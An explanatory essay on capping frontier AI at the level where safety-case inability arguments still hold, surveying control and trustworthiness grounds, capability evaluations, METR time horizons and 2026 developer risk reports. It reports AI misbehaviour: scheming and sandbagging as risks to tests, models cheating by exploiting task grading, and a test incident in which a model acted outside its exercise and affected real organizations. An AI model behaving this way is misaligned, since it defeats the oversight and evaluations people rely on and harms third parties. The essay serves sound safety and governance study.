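# Capping frontier AI capability at the level where inability arguments still hold

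## Safety cases, inability arguments and the idea of a ceiling

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A capability ceiling is an upper limit on these models that developers may not cross until stated conditions are met. It can limit a model's abilities, the resources used to train it, or what its developer may use it for.

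An inability argument shows that a model is too weak to cause a given catastrophe, whatever its users intend and however the model itself tends to behave. One proposal is to cap frontier AI at the level where developers can still make this argument, and to let them go further only when there is some better reason to trust the models. For some harms, frontier models are already near or past that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

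### Safety cases and their four grounds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) notes that the nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicle industries already rely on them. The idea has since spread to AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) finds it in both the safety policies of leading developers and international research agendas.

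*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such an argument would have to contain for advanced AI. The developer first describes the setting and everything it wants to deploy: the models, the software that monitors them and the staff who review flagged outputs. It then replaces the vague claim that nothing terrible will happen with a list of specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) leaving the company's servers. For each outcome, the developer argues that the probability is acceptably low, first for each part of the system alone and then for the parts acting together. The case covers a limited period and has a numerical target, such as a chance of catastrophe below 0.1%.

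Clymer and colleagues sort the possible reasons for believing the probability is low into four categories, which they illustrate with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

- Inability: the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. The AI system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.
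- Control: the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail. The AI system might be able to do harm, but monitoring, isolation and other restrictions prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the robber is free and able, but does not steal. The AI system could cause a catastrophe and reliably behaves in a way that avoids one.
- Deference: the head of the security service says the diamond is secure, and the owner has good reason to believe it. In the AI version, a credible AI advisor vouches for the system.

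A known weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them want to reach a particular answer. Clymer and colleagues cite the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry's author wanted "risk cases" instead, so that reviewers would concentrate on what could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write a risk case to set against the developer's safety case. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of researchers' opinions, includes the same complaint about AI, that having to write a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. The complaint is especially relevant to inability arguments, where the main evidence is that testers looked for a dangerous ability and did not find it.

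### Why inability is the simplest ground, and why it expires

An inability argument rests almost entirely on facts about what the model can do. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the steps of a catastrophe, try hard to train it to succeed, and see whether it still fails. If it fails, the developer need not show that users are well-meaning or that the model has good intentions. The argument should also still hold if the weights are stolen or publicly released, provided the tests allowed for what others might add to the model. Arguments from control, trustworthiness and deference require more. A control argument fails if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the monitoring. A trustworthiness argument requires the developer to predict how the model will behave in untested situations, and to account for the possibility that it behaves well only until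 it has an opportunity to do otherwise. A deference argument relies on an AI advisor that has already been shown to be trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues rate the standard inability argument, which rests on tests for dangerous capabilities, as strong on practicality and on the confidence it can give. They rate it weak on scalability, meaning how powerful a system the argument can cover, because dangerous and useful abilities overlap. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy, weighted by economic value, would probably also be able to copy itself across the internet and earn enough to keep itself running there, which is one of the abilities the tests measure. The argument can also stop holding for a single model if the model keeps learning after release or if someone writes better software around it.

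Control arguments hold for longer than inability arguments, but not indefinitely. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) observes that both require the system's capabilities to be below some threshold. In a control argument, a team of human testers attacks the safeguards, and the developer assumes that the AI could do no better than the testers did. Once a system is about as good as human experts, that assumption is difficult to defend, and the safety case has to rest on the system's trustworthiness.

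### Greenblatt's argument that the later grounds will not be ready

A ceiling is needed only if developers cannot move smoothly from each ground to the next as their models improve. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in January 2025 that they probably cannot. Greenblatt's *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* concerns AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task a person could do remotely. To make a high-assurance case for such a system, a company might have to show that its total contribution to existential risk over its lifetime is below 0.25%. Greenblatt gives companies less than a 20% chance of succeeding if they build and use the first such system within four years.

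Security is the first obstacle. Greenblatt thinks a case this strong would very likely require protecting the weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He doubts that any company could do this within four years, particularly without severely reducing its own productivity.

Greenblatt considers scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers, reasonably likely to begin with, and expects the available evidence to be too weak to exclude it. The essay gives perhaps a 15% chance that everything researchers could check would come out favorably. Even then, Greenblatt might put the probability of scheming at around 3%, and the developer would still have to reduce the risk twelve- or thirteenfold to get it under 0.25%. Control measures could provide some of that reduction, but Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40% chance that they couldn't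 achieve even a tenfold reduction at a cost a competitive company could bear.

On fairly optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimates that slightly weaker AI systems would add about six years' worth of work on the missing safety research before the expert-beating system arrives. About five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold, and these would themselves need a high-assurance case, at least to show that they were not sabotaging the work.

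These figures are one researcher's judgments, and Greenblatt concedes that estimates of scheming depend heavily on starting assumptions. The safety standard is also very strict. For comparison, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, considers letting companies run a risk of about 1% per month, a level it calls enormously high "in one sense". But Greenblatt thinks that even relaxing the standard to 5% risk would probably not lower the level of security a safety case needs.

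Greenblatt thought that a company that could not make its case would not stop. The pause would have to last many years, which would finish the company as a serious competitor, and a relatively careful company might do more good by staying at the frontier and using its models to reduce the risk from others. Greenblatt also wrote that few companies had publicly suggested it might ever be good to slow down for safety. But by September 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. Still, Greenblatt doubts that any company would stop alone for years, which would harm it far more than stopping for weeks.

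### How a ceiling follows

Greenblatt's essay does not propose a ceiling, but it excludes a pause that binds every major developer at once from its reasoning about competition. The case for a ceiling starts from such a pause. If inability arguments hold up to some level of capability and the later grounds are not ready, developers can stop at that level, remain safe for a reason they can demonstrate, and use the time to develop the later grounds. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the underlying logic, which is that safety work takes time at each stage of development, even if AI systems do most of the work.

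The main dispute is over whether this is the right place to stop. AI Futures Project would rather save delay for later, when the risk of going too fast is greatest and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research and governance. A ceiling set by inability puts the delay earlier, when AI systems are less able to help. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* addresses a related worry, that researchers cannot learn to make powerful systems safe without building somewhat more powerful ones, by letting an authority approve particular training runs.

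But stopping late leaves little room for mistakes. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay, points out that current models already speed up work on their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability will go faster than the fifth before it. A rogue developer starting from a permitted model just short of that capability might reach it before anyone noticed. This seems a good reason to stop early and to leave some distance between the cap and the dangerous capability.

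### How a frontier model is made

The possible targets of a ceiling depend on how developers build frontier AI systems, a process the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in stages.

In pretraining, the developer feeds billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units. Pretraining lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A regulator could cap the amount of computation the developer uses, or how well the resulting model predicts text it has not seen. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for hard limits on AI, favors capping computation because it is much easier to control than the capabilities of complex software.

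Post-training makes this base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an automatic procedure rewards the good ones. People can judge which answers are good, or, in mathematics and programming, a computer can check them. This stage needs less computing power than pretraining but can add a lot of ability, so limiting its results would probably require testing the finished model and capping its scores.

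The model's performance also depends on how much computing power it gets when it runs. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps often produce better answers to difficult problems. Developers also add software that gives the model memory, a web browser and other tools, turning it into an agent that can pursue a goal with little supervision. A cap here would limit the computing power per task, the agent's freedom to act, and the kinds of work it may do, including research on new AI.

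According to the same report, improvements in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger pretraining runs. A limit on pretraining alone therefore covers less of what makes a model capable than it once did. Developers can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and some have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, a ceiling on the leading models would also hold back the developers who imitate them.

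### Ceiling, pause, trigger and pace

A full pause halts improvement wherever the frontier is, while a ceiling lets a developer below the line keep improving its models. AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a full pause by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A ceiling can be stricter than a pause if the frontier has already passed the line. *AI breakout time* proposes setting the permitted level two to three years of work away from danger, and therefore calls for developers to destroy the weights of models as recent as GPT-6. In practice, pauses are often partial. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold afterwards while smaller-scale training continued.

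A reporting trigger is a threshold that a developer must report crossing, usually to a regulator, though development can continue. What Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, described in early 2025 as "if-then commitments" fall between a reporting trigger and a ceiling. Under these, the developer takes a certain action, such as improving security or pausing training, if a model reaches a certain capability. Companies wrote such commitments into their responsible scaling policies, and *RSPs are pauses done right* defended them on the ground that they take effect only when a model has abilities relevant to real harms. When the promised action is to stop until safeguards are ready, the commitment is effectively a ceiling. It also depends on the same measurements as a ceiling, and Open Philanthropy worried that capability tests were not mature enough for this use.

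Pacing limits how fast capabilities rise, while a ceiling sets a level they may not pass until someone can show that going further is safe. In one version of pacing from AI Futures Project, companies would have to use 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. In another, they could use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Either rule would delay a dangerous model, but companies would still build it eventually, whether or not anyone could show that it was safe.

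Some proposals combine the two. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. This would create a series of ceilings, and how quickly they rose would depend on how demanding each set of safeguards was. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a single condition, that proper safeguards exist before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability, and acknowledges that meeting it could take decades.

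## Building and testing an inability argument

To argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, a developer has to test the model on safe tasks that stand in for the catastrophe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI), gives the most detailed worked example, which covers cyberattacks. An earlier sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* listed only capability "red lines" and evidence that the model had not crossed them. The template adds the steps between the harm and the evidence, and lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

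### From a harm to a test score

The developer first names the harm. In the template, the developer must prove that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical level of risk.

Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble attacks people have seen before, and novel ones. Testers cannot write tasks for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks the developer monitors how people use the model, commits to revising the safety case if something new turns up, and keeps a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Relying on that plan weakens the idea that an inability argument still holds after someone steals the model, since the developer cannot switch off a stolen copy. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge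 that monitoring may also miss harm from openly released models, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the AI gives a technical non-expert as much help as a cybersecurity apprentice could in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest scenarios, because an AI that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry association, recommends looking for the worst outcomes first, for instance by studying past attacks such as the Morris Worm and NotPetya. Developers should also list the tools, skills and resources that a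 successful attack requires.

The next step is to choose proxy tasks, which testers can run to predict success at the real task. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set tests finding vulnerabilities and another tests exploiting them. A computer can grade both automatically, but the score means little until testers know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search to help. Study volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers, so even this comparison is approximate. Evaluators under commercial pressure might also pick tasks that the model happens to do badly on, which is one reason Goemans and colleagues want outsiders to check the selection.

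Testers can run the tasks as a human uplift trial, in which people attempt them with the model's help. This shows whether the model lets less skilled people do more. Testers can also run an automated test, in which the model works as an agent with little or no help. This covers attackers who build their own agent, which might be more capable than a person using a chat window. In either case, testers try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation, and compare the result with the threshold, here the apprentice's score. To support a claim of inability, the upper end of the result's statistical uncertainty must fall below the threshold.

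Finally, the developer states its assumptions. Goemans and colleagues leave some claims without evidence, including that they have identified every important way a test could underestimate a model. In a finished case, the developer might conclude that this version of the model, with the tools available in March and after training on a particular set of examples, does not raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding vulnerabilities. Anyone judging a ceiling would need all those qualifications, because changing any of them could reverse the conclusion.

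Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to attach probabilities to a fragment of the same template. All seven components of the fragment had to hold, so they needed 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). They doubt that developers could reach this when judging uncertain future events, and a full case would have many more components. Several independent arguments for the same claim might make the target easier to reach. Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist of defeaters and recommend that outside reviewers try to break the argument.

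AISI describes the template as a proof of concept and notes that a full case would also cover the organization, including its safety culture and staff training. Feakins argues that developers have to keep reassessing a system's capabilities throughout its life, which a case written for one deployment decision does not cover.

### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see only failures in n attempts can set this expression equal to 0.05 to find the highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

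| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. So the number of trials testers need depends on how often an attacker can try. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the success rate would have to be at most about 0.005%, and testers would need nearly 60,000 trials without a success to establish that. This is a particular problem for hacking, where attackers can often automate their attempts and see immediately whether one has worked.

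The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one task reveal little about other tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose testers run ten tasks six times each and see 60 failures. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the 60 runs amount to ten independent trials. The testers could not rule out that the model can do 26% of similar tasks, even though the formula gives 4.9% for 60 trials.

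### How a test can underestimate a model

The most common problem is weak elicitation, where testers do not try hard enough or use the wrong methods. METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that will operate the model and to fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs each task in the main set six times and checks whether the limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process were too tight. Under Goemans and colleagues' strictest standard, testers also give the model tools and train it on similar tasks, and they continue until further effort yields little improvement.

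One sign of weak elicitation is that a model fails for trivial reasons, such as misusing a tool, which testers can see in the records of individual runs. Another is that scores are still rising when testing stops. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that covers cyberattacks and manipulation, acknowledges that its tests may not reflect the sophisticated prompting that motivated attackers would use. Some attackers also have resources that testers lack. For example, a state might train a model on a private database of vulnerabilities, and testers could not find out what that would achieve by working with public data.

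Even a thorough test can go out of date as people write better software around the model. Testers can detect this by running an old model again with new tools. Goemans and colleagues suggest following public leaderboards for improvements. Because some improvements will stay secret, they also recommend a conservative threshold, so that a modest improvement after the test does not immediately make the model dangerous.

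Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by the model. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that frontier models could do this, and thought it less relevant to a case about human misuse. METR (2025) checked for it by using AI to review the reasoning that GPT-5 wrote while working, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to much more capable models would take considerable work. The approach also depends on the written reasoning being a reasonable guide to what the model is doing.

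Scores can also provide evidence of sandbagging. Testers might be suspicious if a model scored far below the trend for its family, or did badly on a dangerous task but well on harmless tasks that need the same skills. A large improvement after a little training would be another warning sign, although weak elicitation could produce the same pattern.

A model may also be able to tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this has become more common. Awareness alone does not ruin a test of ability, because a model that still tries its best reveals what it can do. But it makes selective sandbagging possible, since a model has to recognize a test to underperform only there. Awareness is more damaging to tests of trustworthiness, which examine how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Testers can look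 for mentions of testing in the model's reasoning, or check whether its results change when they make the tasks look more like ordinary work.

In its review of GPT-5's reasoning, METR also found many cases of cheating, and it now searches its results for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the task or the grading. Counting these runs as successes exaggerates the model's ability. But counting them all as failures could make an inability argument look stronger than it is, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one.

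### When the tasks become too easy

A benchmark can establish an upper limit on ability only while it includes tasks that models fail. Once models pass nearly all of its tasks, the benchmark is saturated, and a high score no longer shows whether a model could do much harder ones. METR has had this problem with the time horizon, its best-known measure, which is especially relevant to arguments that a model cannot carry out long projects on its own.

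To calculate the time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. It fits a curve to each AI agent's results to predict its chance of success at tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster.

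A model can sometimes succeed at tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. Suppose its chance of success is 50% on one-hour tasks and 80% on 15-minute tasks. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, fitted to the logarithm of task length, would then give it a 1% chance on 99-hour tasks. The curve isn't reliable that far beyond the data, but anyone trying to rule out rare successes has to consider tasks much longer than the published horizon.

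Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and an inability argument depends on the upper figure. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

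The estimates are this fragile because METR has so few long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that three quarters of the tasks with human timings still take less than 1.3 hours. By February the expanded set was nearly saturated, according to METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

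The human times are uncertain too. METR typically has about four human attempts per task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and for some tasks it relies on estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times, as large as the typical variation between people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The measure is therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to whether a model has passed a particular level.

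An inability argument about one kind of harm must also rest on tests of the skills that harm requires, because results in one field are weak evidence about another. METR (2026) found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly.

Some critics think the larger error is overestimating what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task-length estimates based on METR's measure with data on how AI performs at work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated these estimates from a general capability score, so they are not direct METR measurements. If the gap is real, a ceiling based on such estimates would stop developers well before they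 reached the ability it was meant to exclude.

Claude Opus 4.6 saturated the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out a high level of research ability in earlier models, so Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 of its own researchers. They said that the model could not fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Their answers may well have been right, but outsiders cannot repeat a survey of employees as they can a test.

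### Other ways to find an upper limit

The obvious response is to write harder tasks, but this is slow and expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests using AI to estimate task difficulty, which would avoid human timings. The same commenter thinks that even with new methods, METR may be unable to tell whether a model's horizon exceeds about 200 hours.

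METR has nonetheless added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update also includes more open-ended work, at which models are weaker. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

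Testers can also take tasks from real jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Tasks like these leave plenty of room to measure improvement. But an attacker may be able to use work that an employer would reject, so testers need a separate standard for work good enough to cause harm.

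Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help, which bears more directly on misuse arguments. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

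The pilot compared two models on a harmless task and had no group working without AI. It measures how much better one model is than the other, but a safety case would need a group with only ordinary resources, such as internet search, and tasks that represent steps toward the harm. Participants would also have to resemble the attackers in skill and motivation. Such trials can take months, and the developer may have a newer model by the time they finish.

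Fine-tuning is the main response to sandbagging and weak elicitation. Testers train the model further on examples of successful work, then test it on new tasks of the same kind. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could not get around this unless its capabilities had jumped suddenly. But the training can also fail for more mundane reasons. The examples might use a method that does not suit the model when another would, or the model might learn the examples without generalizing to new tasks. Fine-tuning also cannot fix a saturated benchmark, because a model that already passes nearly every task has little room to improve its score.

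Testers can also give models problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, for example, includes open problems in mathematics. A model cannot have memorized the answers, and testers do not need to measure how long people take to solve them. But once someone publishes a solution, later models may have learned from it, so testers need to try all the models they want to compare at about the same time. Unsolved problems are better for revealing new abilities than for ruling out dangerous ones. A model that fails to prove an open conjecture could still find a vulnerability in a power company's software, because that may be much easier.

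## Which inability arguments still hold in 2026

Developers have stopped arguing that their best models are too weak to help with known biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, and now rely on safeguards. Anthropic still makes inability arguments about new kinds of biological weapons and automating AI research, and its argument about loss of control depends partly on what its models cannot do. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes long risk reports and has let METR review parts of them.

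### Biological weapons

Developers gave up the inability argument for known chemical and biological weapons first. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July OpenAI similarly classified ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. Neither company had shown that its model could give that much help, and OpenAI called its decision a precaution.

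Later test scores made such precautions easier to justify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, gives results from September. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology test that includes images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. It did badly on another test, about evading DNA synthesis companies' screening, but Anthropic doubts that this test predicts real-world success. The company concludes that the model may have crossed the threshold and treats it as if it had.

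Instead of an inability argument, Anthropic relies on classifiers (software that checks conversations and blocks dangerous ones), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against weight theft. It rates the remaining risk as low but not negligible.

Safeguards like these can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Paid contractors are an unlikely source of biological attacks, but an inability argument would not have depended on the classifiers.

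Anthropic still makes an inability argument for new weapons. A model would reach Anthropic's threshold if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. Reviewers also found that the model rarely had new ideas and sometimes presented guessed figures as fact.

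Another exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from those of the plant disease specialists, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. These specialists were not necessarily world leaders, so the model could still fall short of Anthropic's threshold, but it does seem to close part of the gap. Anthropic admits some uncertainty about its conclusion and restricts access to the model's advanced biology abilities anyway. MCNAIR, which reviewed the finding from outside, points out that it depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. These are hard to repeat for every new model.

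### Cyberattacks

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues used cyberattacks as their worked example of an inability argument. By April 2026, Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software under Project Glasswing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was less clear.

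Two months later Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks", and it did not claim inability. The safeguards had changed. *Behold Mythos!* explains that classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation or building cutting-edge AI. When they detect one, Fable 5 can refuse it or hand it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

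Fable 5.1 followed in September, with the strongest hacking abilities of any model Anthropic had released. Anthropic set its filters cautiously, accepting that they would block some harmless requests, but it lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities.

OpenAI reached a similar position in August 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI #181* reports that OpenAI classified its Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly — 10 Aug–14 Aug 2026* reports that OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests showed significant progress in hacking and agentic programming. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra to the public, so even the top rating delayed the model but did not cap it.

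### Automation of AI research

Anthropic still claims that its models cannot automate AI research, even though Claude leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Its reasons for Mythos 5.1 are that it has not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and that the model is not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

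Waiting for progress to double is a poor way to enforce a ceiling. The doubling would show up only after researchers had used the model for some time, and by then the model could have helped to build its successor. A regulator would need evidence from before the model was used, and that evidence has become weaker. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritize.

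METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Other researchers cannot easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers speed up. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret that evidence.

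The thresholds have also moved. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Developers can have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more, but a cap would offer little protection if the developer could redefine it whenever a model came close.

Anthropic also restricts customers' use of its models to build frontier AI, and its system card for Fable 5 describes a safeguard that sends such requests to an Opus model. This restriction does little about the main danger, which comes from the developer's own researchers using the models to build better ones. The August report also covers an unreleased model, Model 2, which scores higher on substituting for researchers, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A ceiling on AI research would therefore have to cover unreleased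 models.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. An inability argument for this risk might be that the models could not hide what they were doing or keep themselves running.

Anthropic's inability claims have become weaker. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low, though not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. By August 2026, Anthropic claimed only that models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The rest of its argument concerned how likely the models were to pursue aims their developers did not intend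 (misalignment) and how well monitoring would limit the harm. Anthropic also raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low".

Incidents during testing contributed to the change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic had already reported three other cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

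In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, with the "low" rating for the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

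The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted the review, but did neither.

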